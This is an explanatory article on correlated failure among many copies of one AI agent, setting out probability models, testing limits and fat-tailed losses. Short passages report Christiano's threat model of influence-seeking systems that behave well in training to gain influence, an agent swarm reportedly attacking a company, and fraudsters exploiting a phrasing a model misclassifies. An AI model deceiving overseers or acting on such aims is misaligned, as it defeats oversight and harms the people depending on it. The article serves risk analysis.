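# Independent and correlated failure among many copies of one AI agent

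## Independent failure and correlated failure

When one AI agent runs as thousands of copies, their failures can be independent or correlated. Independent failures have separate causes and occur at a low, fairly steady rate, while correlated failures have a shared cause that can make many copies fail on the same day. The average failure rate that most tests of AI systems produce can be identical in both cases, even though the worst day is far more harmful when failures are correlated.

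An agent can fail in these ways without seeking power or hiding its aims. For example, it might delete a customer's records after misreading an instruction, or send a payment without checking the account number.

### One model, many copies

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define AI agents as AI systems that plan and carry out interactions with an open-ended outside world, such as phoning a restaurant or ordering shoes from a website. Most current agents are built around a large language model, an artificial neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word. Engineers call the ordinary software around the model scaffolding. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists its usual parts: code that turns the model's text into actions, channels that return the results,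 access to outside tools, and some form of memory. The agent works in a loop. The model writes a next step, the scaffolding carries it out, and the model receives the outcome as more text before writing the following step.

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that store what it learned in training. Running the model means doing arithmetic with those numbers on some input, which normally doesn't change them, so one set of weights can serve any number of sessions at the same time. Each session is an instance, or copy, of the agent, and all the instances in use at a given time make up its fleet. Chan and colleagues compare an instance to a running process on a computer. Someone can open the same word processor in several windows, each with its own document, and each instance likewise has its own user, interaction history, tools and memory. An instance doesn't need its own machine,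 since one chip can handle requests from several instances in a single batch.

Many agents share the same model mainly because of cost. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a leading model is expensive and copying it costs almost nothing, so developers can spread the expense over millions of instances. Companies usually don't make their agents differ from one another, because they would have to pay for the differences and would lose the convenience of maintaining one predictable product. *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on standards for identifying AI agents, treats two deployments of the same weights as the same model even if they behave differently in context, and notes that a single agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances.

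There is no close parallel among human workers. A firm with 10,000 clerks employs people who went to different schools and picked up different bad habits. A shared training manual or boss can lead them to make the same mistakes, but copies of an agent have the same training and identical weights.

### Where copies still differ

Identical weights do not make identical behaviour. At each step the model computes a probability for every candidate next word, and the software normally draws one of them at random. Two instances that receive the same request, letter for letter, can therefore answer differently, and one may blunder where the other does not. (An operator can switch the random draw off, so that the software always takes the likeliest word. Then this source of variety mostly disappears.)

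The instances also do different work. One may be booking travel while another edits code, and a weakness in reading spreadsheets causes failures only in instances that have to read one. Even similar tasks are worded differently, and Reid and colleagues say that a change in phrasing or spelling can dramatically alter an agent's performance.

Copies also vary because their histories differ. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance partly by its memory and past interactions, and treats a copied agent as diverging from its parent over time. Reid and colleagues add that agents may lose track of earlier instructions as a session grows longer. An instance late in a long session may therefore stop following a rule that a fresh one still follows.

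All this spreads out the failures, but less than it might seem to. Each instance makes its own random draw, but the same weights produce the probabilities for all of them. Suppose an instance has a one-in-a-million chance of issuing a disastrous command on an ordinary request, and a nine-in-ten chance on a request with some unusual file format. The draws are independent in both cases, but if a software update exposes every instance to the unusual format on the same day, about nine in ten of them will issue the command that day.

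Reid and colleagues describe something close to this, which they call a "spiky" capability profile. A model may do superbly on expert coding problems and badly on a basic web page. They stress that they mean consistent strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task, not luck that varies from one attempt to the next. The weaknesses come from the weights, so every copy in the fleet shares them, whereas an unlucky attempt affects only one instance.

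### The terms, with alarm clocks

If a town has 1,000 alarm clocks and each fails to ring on one morning in 1,000, each clock's failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Similarly, an agent's per-action failure rate is the average probability that a single action is a serious failure, such as deleting a database or paying the wrong person. The average covers everything the agent does, including both easy and odd requests.

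Now suppose that the clocks run on batteries, and that each battery dies in its own time. These are independent failures. Learning that one household overslept gives no information about the household next door. In the language of probability, the chance that two given clocks both fail is the product of their separate chances:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Suppose instead that the clocks are perfectly reliable but run on mains power, and that the town has a power cut on one night in 1,000. Each clock still fails on one morning in 1,000. But when one fails, they all fail, so the chance that two given clocks both fail is 1/1,000, a thousand times the chance if they failed independently. Failures that coincide more often than the product rule predicts are correlated failures. The power cut is their common cause, a single condition that makes many units likely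 to fail at the same time.

Both towns average one late sleeper a morning. The battery town is usually close to that average. On most mornings nobody or one person oversleeps, occasionally two or three do, and eight would oversleep on the same morning less than once in two hundred years. In the mains town nobody oversleeps for nearly three years, and then everyone does. The averages agree because the average number of failures is the number of clocks multiplied by each clock's chance of failing, regardless of how the clocks are connected.

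The same holds for agents. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 copies that together average one serious failure a day. If the failures are independent, one instance might send an invoice to the wrong client on Monday and another might overwrite a spreadsheet on Wednesday. The operator apologises, restores the file and moves on. If the failures have a common cause, there may be none for years, until a supplier changes the way it writes dates and several thousand instances cancel their customers' orders within the hour. Before that day, the fleet with the common cause has the better safety record. Real fleets presumably have both kinds of failure, with isolated ones happening regularly and many at once only rarely.

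Testing one copy at a time does not show whether a fleet's failures are independent or correlated. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, argues more generally that standard evaluations measure whether a single deployment improves on a baseline, so a model can score highest on all of them and still add correlated risk to each system that uses it.

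Adding more copies as a safety check does not help. Reid and colleagues give an invented case in which a bank uses five agents against fraud, with separate agents for tasks such as monitoring transactions and scoring risk. All five are variants of the same underlying model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that this model consistently misclassifies, so all five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. If the agents failed independently, it would take five separate mistakes for a fraud to get through, but here one shared mistake is enough.

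Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse and distinguish it from cases in which agents talk each other into an error. Failures can also cluster through contact, when one instance's bad output becomes the next instance's input. In another of their invented cases, a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", and the agents downstream order the materials, rearrange the factory and book the trucks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) makes a similar distinction for insurance, separating a single point of failure, correlation, in which a shared outside trigger raises the losses of independent deployments, and systemic risk, which comes from interactions between agents. A fleet whose copies never exchange messages is safe from errors that spread by contact but is still exposed to anything that affects all the copies at once.

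### Where the worry comes from

In *What failure looks like* (2019), an influential early statement, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a society that hands more and more of its work to automated systems, some of which have picked up a tendency to seek influence. He offered this as an alternative to the picture of AI catastrophe as a single malicious system that takes its makers by surprise. The influence-seeking systems behave well during training and early use because good behaviour is how they gain influence. Their incentives change when, eventually, "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". Christiano expected the trigger to be a local shock, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong in response and make the disturbance larger. This pushes other systems further from the conditions they trained under, and those begin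 to fail as well.

Much of this story depends on influence-seeking, but the last step does not. Systems can fail without having any aims when the world no longer resembles their training data, and Christiano himself remarked that many things besides machine learning break under those conditions. Influence-seeking changes the aftermath. In his account, the key difference from an ordinary accident is that powerful systems remain afterwards which people probably cannot get rid of. If a fleet of agents is merely reckless, the damage may be terrible, but people can switch the fleet off and start repairs. Christiano also worried that a society good at catching small failures might never get a medium-sized warning, and this concern applies equally to reckless agents.

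Later writers have described joint failure without the hidden ambition. In a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and several dozen colleagues observe that some risks from groups of agents come from general incompetence or vulnerability, regardless of the agents' objectives. Will Anderson, a research strategist at the foundation, wrote *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He argues that when something in one instance's situation causes it to misbehave, other instances are likely to follow, even if none of them holds a lasting goal of its own. The behaviour may pass from agent to agent, or something in their shared environment, such as a company's code repository, may trigger it in each of them separately. He considers such failures less risky than a conspiracy of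 scheming agents, but thinks that AI companies underestimate them.

The report by Hammond and colleagues also defines the problem, under the heading "Homogeneity and Correlated Failures". Only well-resourced organisations can build the most advanced models, so there are few such models. If that continues, many agents will run on a small number of similar models, which will become critical points in the network of everything that depends on them. Agents built on similar models carry correlated risks because they share ways of failing, security holes and biases. Overlap in different developers' training data could make this worse, and so could training new models on the output of old ones.

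Part of this rests on a forecast about the market, and the report acknowledges in a footnote that new developers had very recently produced cheaper models of the highest quality. If that continues, agents across the economy may use a wider range of models, though perhaps ones still trained on much the same text. The forecast hardly matters for a fleet of copies of one agent, because they all share the same underlying model. The definition doesn't specify the size of the effect, so agents with the same training "might fail non-independently" even if the correlation is too small to notice.

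*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, starts from the premise that financial distress is mostly particular to one institution, so the rest of the system can absorb it. The premise fails when many decision-makers share a model, because one fault in it reaches all of them as a common shock. In the paper's mathematics, some of the resulting loss remains however large the fleet grows. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative, and say the central problem they leave unsolved is calibration against real deployments.

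No single source supplies that calibration. Probability theory can be used to calculate how bad the worst day would be for any assumed degree of correlation, but the assumption has to come from elsewhere. Studies of past disasters, and of how people and regulators value large accidents, help show how large the losses could be and whether a thousand harms at once count for more than a thousand spread over years. The market for credit risk before 2008 is a real-world example of professionals estimating correlation and betting on their estimates. Experiments on language models come closest to measuring correlation directly, since a researcher can sample one model thousands of times on the same input, or give many different models the same questions. Agent benchmarks record how one agent does on repeated attempts at a task, though the tasks are usually tidier than real work. Incidents can establish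 that copies sometimes fail together, but a list of incidents leaves out the days when nothing happened, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. Trials of mixed models and of gradual rollouts can indicate how much of the correlation an operator can remove, and what the operator has to give up to do so.

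## The probability that many copies fail at once

A hypothetical fleet can show how much the worst day depends on the connections between copies. It has 10,000 copies, each taking 100 consequential actions a day, and on average one action in a million is a serious failure. The fleet therefore takes a million actions a day and averages one serious failure a day. A single copy would work for about 27 years, on average, before its first serious failure, so a month of testing one copy would almost certainly reveal no serious failures.

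### The chance of at least one failure

An action goes right with probability 1 − p, where p is the per-action failure rate. If failures are independent, these probabilities multiply, and N actions all go right with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

One copy takes 36,500 actions in a year and has a 3.6 percent chance of failing at least once in that time. The whole fleet takes a million actions in a day and has a 63 percent chance of at least one failure that day. The fleet averages one failure a day, but some days have two or three and others have none, so the daily chance is below 100 percent.

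The same arithmetic limits what a test can find. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000. A test of 10,000 prompts finds one harmful answer on average, but none 36.8 percent of the time.

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so (1 − p)^N is almost exactly e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. This approximation depends only on Np, the expected number of failures, which statisticians write as λ (lambda). A fleet of 1,000 copies that each take 1,000 actions a day would have the same chance of a day without failures as the example fleet.

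An operator also wants to know how many failures to expect on a bad day. For independent failures, the binomial distribution gives the exact chance of k failures in N actions:

P(k failures) = C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N actions fail. With a million actions this is awkward to compute, and the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answer from λ alone:

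P(k failures) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here k! is k multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1. With λ = 1, a day has no failures with probability 36.8 percent, one failure with the same probability, two with 18.4 percent and three with 6.1 percent. Five or more failures occur on about one day in 273, and ten or more on about one day in 9 million, or once in nearly 25,000 years. If the copies fail independently, an operator with enough staff to clean up four failures a day will rarely need more.

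### Three fleets with the same average

Two fleets can have the same average number of failures but differ in whether their copies fail together. In the independent fleet, every failure has its own cause, as above. In the common-cause fleet, no copy ever fails alone, but each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something, perhaps a bad software update, makes all 10,000 copies fail once. This fleet also averages one failure a day.

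In the mixed fleet, nine tenths of failures are independent and average 0.9 a day. The other tenth come from a common cause that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring each day and makes every copy fail once. With 10,000 copies, this adds an average of 10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 failures a day, which again brings the total to one.

| | Independent fleet | Common-cause fleet | Mixed fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
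| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Days with at least one failure | 63% | 0.01% | 59% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a day | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average wait for a day when every copy fails | effectively forever | 27 years | 274 years |

The mixed fleet is the hardest of these to recognise. It has a 96 percent chance of getting through ten years without a mass failure. During those years its operator counts an average of 0.9 failures a day, and the counts vary from day to day just as independent failures would. The fleet therefore looks like an independent one with a 10 percent lower failure rate, because the remaining tenth of its long-run average comes from mass failures and none has happened yet.

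These examples assume that a common cause makes each copy fail only once. If the cause lasted all day and made every action fail, the same average could come from a million failures on one day in a million.

### How correlation widens the swings

The variance of the daily count is the average squared distance between the count and the count's average. Counting copies is easier here than counting actions, so let N be the number of copies, 10,000, and p the chance that a given copy fails on a given day, about 1 in 10,000.

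Each copy by itself contributes p(1 − p) to the variance. Each pair of copies contributes twice its covariance, which is the chance that both fail minus the p² that independence would predict. The pairwise error correlation r is the covariance divided by p(1 − p), so the covariance is r × p(1 − p). There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and adding everything up gives

Variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

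Correlation inflates the variance by the factor in square brackets, which survey statisticians call the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to the statistician Leslie Kish, who in 1965 was working on surveys that sample people in clusters.

In the mixed fleet, the probability that a common-cause day makes two given copies both fail is 1 in 100,000. Both failing by coincidence is more than a thousand times rarer, so the chance that both fail is about 0.00001. Subtracting p² (0.00000001) barely changes this, and dividing by p(1 − p), about 0.0001, gives a correlation of about 0.1. The bracket is then 1 + 9,999 × 0.1, or about 1,000. The independent fleet has a variance of about 1, so the mixed fleet has a variance of about 1,000. Its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about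 32 failures, compared with 1 for the independent fleet. In the common-cause fleet, the correlation is 1 and the standard deviation is 100.

Correlations much smaller than 0.1 still matter because (N − 1) multiplies r. With 10,000 copies, a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the variance. Two given copies would then fail on the same day about once in 50 million days, compared with once in 100 million days if they were independent, a difference nobody could detect by watching only those two.

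Correlation also removes the predictability that a fleet usually gains from size. With a million copies, the independent fleet would average 100 failures a day with a standard deviation of 10, but the mixed fleet's standard deviation would still be about 32 times its average. In Nagaraj and Lee's mathematics, this variation is the part of the loss that remains however large the fleet becomes.

### Models in which the risk varies from day to day

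Mixture models produce correlated failures by letting the failure probability q vary from day to day. On any given day, every copy fails independently with probability q. If one copy has failed, that day is more likely to have a high q, so the other copies are more likely to fail too.

The size of the correlation follows in two steps. On a day with probability q, two given copies both fail with probability q². Averaged over all days, that is p² plus the variance of q, where p is the average of q. So the covariance between two copies is the variance of q, and

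r = Var(q) / [p(1 − p)].

A fleet whose risk is the same every day has no correlation, and the more the risk swings, the higher the correlation.

The simplest mixture is the common-shock model, in which a day is either ordinary or disastrous. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses it for different language models answering the same questions, where some questions defeat every model. The idea of a shared-failure component goes back to a 1967 paper by the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin. For a fleet, let π be the daily chance of the shock, which makes every copy fail, and let α₀ be the chance that a given copy fails on an ordinary day. Then

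Average failure rate of a copy = π + (1 − π)α₀,

All-fail rate of m copies = π + (1 − π)α₀^m.

As m grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the all-fail rate approaches π. In the mixed fleet, π is 1 in 100,000 and α₀ is about 9 in 100,000, so one copy fails on about 1 day in 10,000 and two given copies both fail on about 1 day in 100,000. The all-fail rate is still about 1 day in 100,000 with three copies, or with 10,000. If the copies failed independently, two would fail together on 1 day in 100 million and three on 1 day in a trillion. Adding a second copy to check the first therefore makes failure about 10 times rarer, compared with 10,000 times if the copies were independent, and a third copy adds almost nothing.

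A real shock may spare some copies. Suppose each copy had a nine-in-ten chance of failing on the bad day, as with the unusual file format described earlier. About 9,000 of the 10,000 copies would fail, but the chance that all of them failed, 0.9^10,000, would be practically zero. For large fleets, the chance that more than, say, 1,000 copies fail is therefore more informative than the chance that all of them do.

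The beta-binomial model allows any number of grades between an ordinary day and a disastrous one. It can be simulated as follows:

1. Each morning, draw the day's failure probability q from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.
2. Let each copy fail or not, independently, with probability q.
3. Count the failures, and repeat for many days.

The two parameters of the beta curve, a and b, can be calculated from the average p and the correlation r. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, set s = (1 − r)/r, a = p × s and b = (1 − p) × s. They apply the model to repeated answers from one language model, so each question, rather than each day, has its own probability.

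With p = 1/10,000 and r = 0.1, s is 9, a is 0.0009 and b is about 9. This fleet has the same average, pairwise correlation and variance as the mixed fleet, but its failures are distributed differently. Failures occur on about one day in 158, and on those days about 158 copies fail on average. At least 1,000 copies fail on the same day about once every 12 years, compared with once every 274 years in the mixed fleet. But the chance that all 10,000 copies fail on the same day is less than 1 in 10^34, compared with 1 in 100,000 in the mixed fleet.

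The operator of the beta-binomial fleet would probably see a day with dozens of failures within a year or two, and would then know that something connects the copies. The mixed fleet's daily counts could match the independent model for a century, and then every copy could fail in one day without warning.

### Why pairwise correlation does not fix the all-fail rate

Two fleets can have the same correlation between every pair of copies and still differ greatly in the probability that many copies fail at once. The reason applies even to small fleets, and an old example attributed to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein shows it with three copies.

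Suppose each of three copies fails with probability 1/2. The first two fail independently, so the four rows of this table are equally likely. The last two columns show two possible rules for whether the third copy fails.

| First copy | Second copy | Third copy, if it fails when exactly one other fails | Third copy, if it fails when the others do the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | works | fails |
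| fails | works | fails | works |
| works | fails | fails | works |
| works | works | works | fails |

Under either rule, the third copy fails in two of the four rows, so its failure rate is 1/2. It is also independent of each of the other copies individually. For example, the first and third copies both fail in exactly one row of four, which matches the product rule's 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for independent failures. The same is true of every other pair. Measuring all three failure rates and all three pairwise correlations would therefore give the same numbers under both rules, and also if the third copy tossed its own coin.

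The chance that all three fail still differs. It is 0 under the first rule (exclusive-or), because the third copy always works when the other two fail. It is 1/4 under the second rule and 1/8 with a separate coin.

Chen uses the two extreme cases to prove that, for three or more models, pairwise statistics cannot determine the all-fail rate. Chen presents this as a classical fact, but it matters in practice because researchers commonly report average pairwise correlation. Chen also finds that a Gaussian copula, the formula that credit markets relied on before 2008, understates how often real language models all fail together, even when it matches their pairwise correlations.

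Even if an operator doesn't know how two failures are connected, their individual rates limit how likely both are to happen. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the Fréchet bounds. If one safety control fails with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, the chance that both fail is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂. Two controls that each miss one bad action in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if they were independent. Without evidence of independence, the bounds guarantee only that they miss no more than one in 100, the same as a single control.

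If each copy has a daily failure chance of 1 in 10,000, the chance that all of them fail on the same day cannot exceed 1 in 10,000, no matter how many copies there are. The common-cause fleet reaches this limit.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose the operator watches the fleet for 30 days and sees no mass failure. If the chance of a mass failure is x each day and the days are independent, the probability of n days without one is (1 − x)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of x that makes this probability 5 percent. If x were larger, more than 95 percent of n-day periods would include a mass failure. Solving (1 − x)^n = 0.05 with the approximation used earlier gives nx ≈ 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n, which is about 10 percent when n is 30.

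This is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces discussion of the rule in medicine to 1975 and describes using it for side effects that never appear in a trial. Kaur credits the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

After 30 clean days, the upper bound on the rate of mass failure is about 10 percent a day, or roughly one failure every ten days. The common-cause fleet's rate, 1 in 10,000, is a thousand times lower. According to the exact figures in *R-BED*, 29 clean trials put the rate below 10 percent, 299 below 1 percent and 2,995 below 0.1 percent. By Kaur's calculation, a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean trials, and 1 in 100,000 takes 299,572. At one trial a day, that is 82 years for the common-cause fleet and 820 years for the mixed one.

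The rule of three requires independent trials, so it can't be applied to the fleet's individual actions, because on any one day all the copies face the same common cause. The fleet takes 30 million actions in 30 days, and if none of them fail, the rule puts the per-action failure rate below 1 in 10 million. But in the common-cause fleet the true rate is 1 in a million, ten times higher, and the fleet has a 99.7 percent chance of a month without failures. The bound should be wrong one time in 20, but here it would be wrong almost every time.

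Kaur therefore asks testers to state what they count as a trial. An expert who sends a model 100 probing messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur also examines a result in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, where four of 328 test prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported the number of prompts, so readers cannot work out how often a single response is harmful, which is what matters to users.

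Effective sample size puts a number on the information that correlation removes. It is the number of observations divided by the design effect:

Effective sample size = N / [1 + (N − 1)r].

With a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 copies observed on one day give about as much information about the average failure rate as 10 independent copies would. The equivalent number of independent copies never exceeds 1/r, where r is the correlation, however many copies there are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of people's votes on AI answers, rearranges the formula to find how many correlated observations a tester needs to match a given number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, matching nine independent observations takes 81 correlated ones, matching 9.9 takes 891, and matching ten is impossible.

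Zhang and Martinez measured this effect by asking seven openly available models to judge whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item. On the part of their data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgments was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the most strongly correlated model, using twenty judgments instead of ten would raise the effective sample size only from 1.116 to 1.123.

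These figures are probably too high for a fleet on an ordinary day. The models were fairly small, had a yes-or-no task, and received the same item each time, while copies at work mostly handle different requests. The figures are more relevant when every copy receives the same unusual input, because the copies are then in much the same position as a model judging one item repeatedly.

Effective sample size describes how precisely a test estimates an average, and Kaur cautions that using it in the rule of three gives only a rough approximation. For a rare common cause, 30 days of testing count as 30 trials, not 300, because each day either had the cause or didn't, however many copies were running.

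When mass failures are rare, seeing one is much stronger evidence about how often they happen than a clean record is. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model: that it fails on one prompt in 10,000, or half as often. A clean run of 520 prompts lowers the odds of the worse hypothesis by less than 3 percent, whereas a single failure in those prompts nearly doubles them. At a failure rate of one in 100, the clean run becomes the stronger evidence, because failures are common enough for their absence to be surprising. So tests of ordinary size can reveal a lot about frequent failures but very little about a cause that appears once in decades.

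Even counting 30 separate days as 30 trials may be too generous. If the software around the agents doesn't change all month, a fault that only a software change would expose has had no chance to appear, and the whole month is closer to one trial. An operator can get more trials by deliberately varying the conditions, for example by giving test copies altered date formats, broken tools and misleading files. Each new situation then counts as a new trial, while repeating an old one on a thousand more copies adds little to what the first few showed. But the result applies only to situations like those in the test. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which harm occurs only in circumstances that are almost absent from the test and almost always present in deployment. A test that finds no harm then sets no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment.

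## How large the losses can get

Failures differ greatly in how much damage they do, which the counts in the previous section don't reflect. One agent may waste an hour of a clerk's time, while another deletes a company's customer records. The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the rare, extreme values lie. Losses are fat-tailed (or heavy-tailed) when very large ones are common enough to dominate the total.

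### Two sets of a million incidents

Suppose a million incidents cost $3,000 each on average, or $3 billion altogether. The losses might follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a loss larger than x dollars is

P(loss > x) = e^(−x/3,000).

Every additional $3,000 makes a loss about 2.7 times rarer. On average, one loss in a million exceeds $3,000 × ln(1,000,000), or about $41,000, so the largest of the million losses is typically near that size.

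The losses might instead follow a power law, also called a Pareto distribution. If no incident costs less than $1,000, then

P(loss > x) = (1,000/x)^α,

where α is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail. The mean is 1,000 × α/(α − 1), so an exponent of 1.5 gives $3,000 again. Doubling the size of a loss makes it only 2.8 times rarer, whether the step is from $2,000 to $4,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. The size that one loss in a million exceeds is 1,000 × 1,000,000^(1/1.5), or $10 million.

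| | Exponential | Power law, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Median loss | $2,100 | $1,600 |
| Incidents costing more than $41,000 | about 1 | about 3,800 |
| Share of the total from the costliest 1% | 6% | 22% |
| Typical size of the largest loss | $41,000 | $10 million |

A typical incident causes a smaller loss under the power law, so someone who looked at only a handful of incidents would probably think the power-law losses were milder.

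Ten times as many incidents would add about $7,000 to the largest loss under an exponential distribution, but would make the largest loss 4.6 times as large under a power law. Newman derives in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the largest of n values from a power law grows in proportion to n^(1/α).

### When past averages mislead

The variance of a power law is infinite if the exponent is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite if the exponent is 1 or less. Any real set of losses has a finite average, of course. Newman explains that an infinite mean shows up as instability: the average differs enormously from one sample to the next, so the average of past losses is no guide to the next batch. His estimate of the exponent for the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths relative to population, is 0.8. (Newman's own figures are one higher, because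 his exponent describes the chance of a value near x, not above it.)

When the exponent is between 1 and 2, the mean loss is finite but hard to estimate. With finite variance, four times as much data halves the typical error in an average. With an exponent of 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data, and with 1.1 it takes about 2,000 times as much. Most averages of past losses are also too low, because most samples are missing the very large losses that pull up the true mean.

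When the tail exponent is below 1, more data doesn't help estimate the average loss. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point out that the average keeps rising as losses accumulate. With an exponent of 0.7, ten times as many incidents would typically make the average about 2.7 times as high.

Chen and Wang accept that losses are limited by the amount of money in the world, but they still defend infinite-mean models because in many cases these fit the data better than finite-mean ones. An analyst can impose a maximum loss, but the mean then depends largely on the maximum chosen. With an exponent of 0.7 and a minimum loss of $1,000, the mean is about $290,000 if no loss can exceed $10 billion, and about $580,000 if the limit is $100 billion. Half of all incidents cost less than $2,700 in both cases, and ordinary loss records contain almost nothing to help choose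 between the two limits.

Insurers normally cope with uncertain losses by pooling many of them. Chen and Wang review results showing that pooling fails for independent Pareto losses with an exponent of 1 or less. A firm that spreads its stake across many such risks is more likely to exceed any given level of loss than one that puts the same stake into a single risk, because each extra risk adds another chance of a loss far larger than the rest.

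### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. It has two central theorems, one about maxima and one about the values above a high threshold.

The theorem about maxima is a counterpart of the central limit theorem, which explains why so many sums follow a bell curve. Take the largest of many independent draws from the same distribution, then shift and rescale it as the number of draws grows. If its distribution settles into any fixed shape, that shape belongs to one of three families:

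- The Gumbel shape arises from light tails such as the exponential. In the example above, the chance that the largest loss is even twice the typical $41,000 is about one in a million.
- The Fréchet shape arises from power laws. The largest loss in the power-law example has a 30 percent chance of exceeding $20 million and a 3 percent chance of exceeding $100 million.
- The Weibull shape arises from many distributions with a fixed upper limit, such as payments by an agent whose bank blocks anything over $500.

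The other theorem concerns excesses, the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold. For nearly all the distributions that statisticians use, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) sorts tails by the sign of ξ. A positive ξ means a fat tail, zero means a light tail, and a negative ξ means a tail with an upper limit. For a power law, ξ is 1/α, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

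When losses have a fat tail, the larger a loss already is, the more it is expected to grow. If a power-law loss with an exponent of 1.5 has passed $1 million, its expected final size is $3 million, and if it has passed $10 million, its expected final size is $30 million. By contrast, if an exponential loss with an average excess of $3,000 has passed $30,000, its expected final size is $33,000, because the average excess stays the same however large the loss already is.

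Both theorems assume independent draws from one unchanging distribution, a strong assumption for agents that share a model and receive frequent updates. Researchers have also used extreme value theory to forecast a model's rare failures from small tests, but they applied it to probabilities rather than sums of money.

### Estimating the exponent from few losses

The standard way to estimate a tail exponent is the Hill estimator. An analyst chooses a threshold, divides each loss above it by the threshold, takes the natural logarithm of each result and averages the logarithms. The estimated exponent is 1 divided by that average.

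A single incident can change whether the estimated mean loss is finite. Suppose five losses exceed a $1 million threshold: $1.2, $1.5, $2, $4 and $12 million. The natural logarithms of the losses divided by the threshold average 1.03, so the estimated exponent is 0.97, which implies an infinite mean. If the largest loss had been $3 million, the estimate would have been 1.33, which implies a finite mean.

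Under Newman's formula, the standard error of the estimated exponent is about the estimate divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold. With five losses and an estimate of 0.97, the standard error is 0.43. If the true exponent is 1, an analyst needs about 400 losses above the threshold to reduce the standard error to 0.05, which is only just enough to tell 0.9 from 1.

These 400 must all come from the tail. A lower threshold gives more data but brings in ordinary losses that don't follow the power law. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1 to 5 percent of the sample, so getting 400 incidents in the tail requires collecting 8,000 to 40,000. Analysts usually calculate the estimate at many thresholds and look for a range where it stays steady. Chen and Wang show such a range for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, where the exponent is about 0.85,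 but they also mention AT&T share data with no steady range.

The method used to estimate the exponent can introduce larger errors than chance does. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with an exponent of 1.5. A common shortcut, fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes, gave 1.26 with a stated error of 0.02. A formula closely related to Hill's gave 1.500.

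Insurers often have far less data. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) explains that claims can take decades to settle, and that reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) may never learn the full size of a claim that exceeds their contract limit. They combine the few relevant losses with data on similar risks and expert opinion, and sometimes have to set a price without any data.

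The largest losses can also fall below a power law. Albrecher and Beirlant describe German flood losses from 1980 to 2013, measured as a share of the value of the country's buildings. The yearly totals follow a power law except for the 15 largest, which are smaller than it implies. This suggests a maximum of about 0.28 percent. The largest claims can also be smaller than a power law implies because insurers inspect them more closely.

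### Many small losses from one cause

A fleet of agents can have a fat-tailed daily loss even if no single failure is expensive. Suppose each failure in the example fleet of 10,000 copies costs exactly $3,000. The independent fleet then almost never loses as much as $30,000 in a day, while the common-cause fleet, with the same average loss, occasionally loses $30 million.

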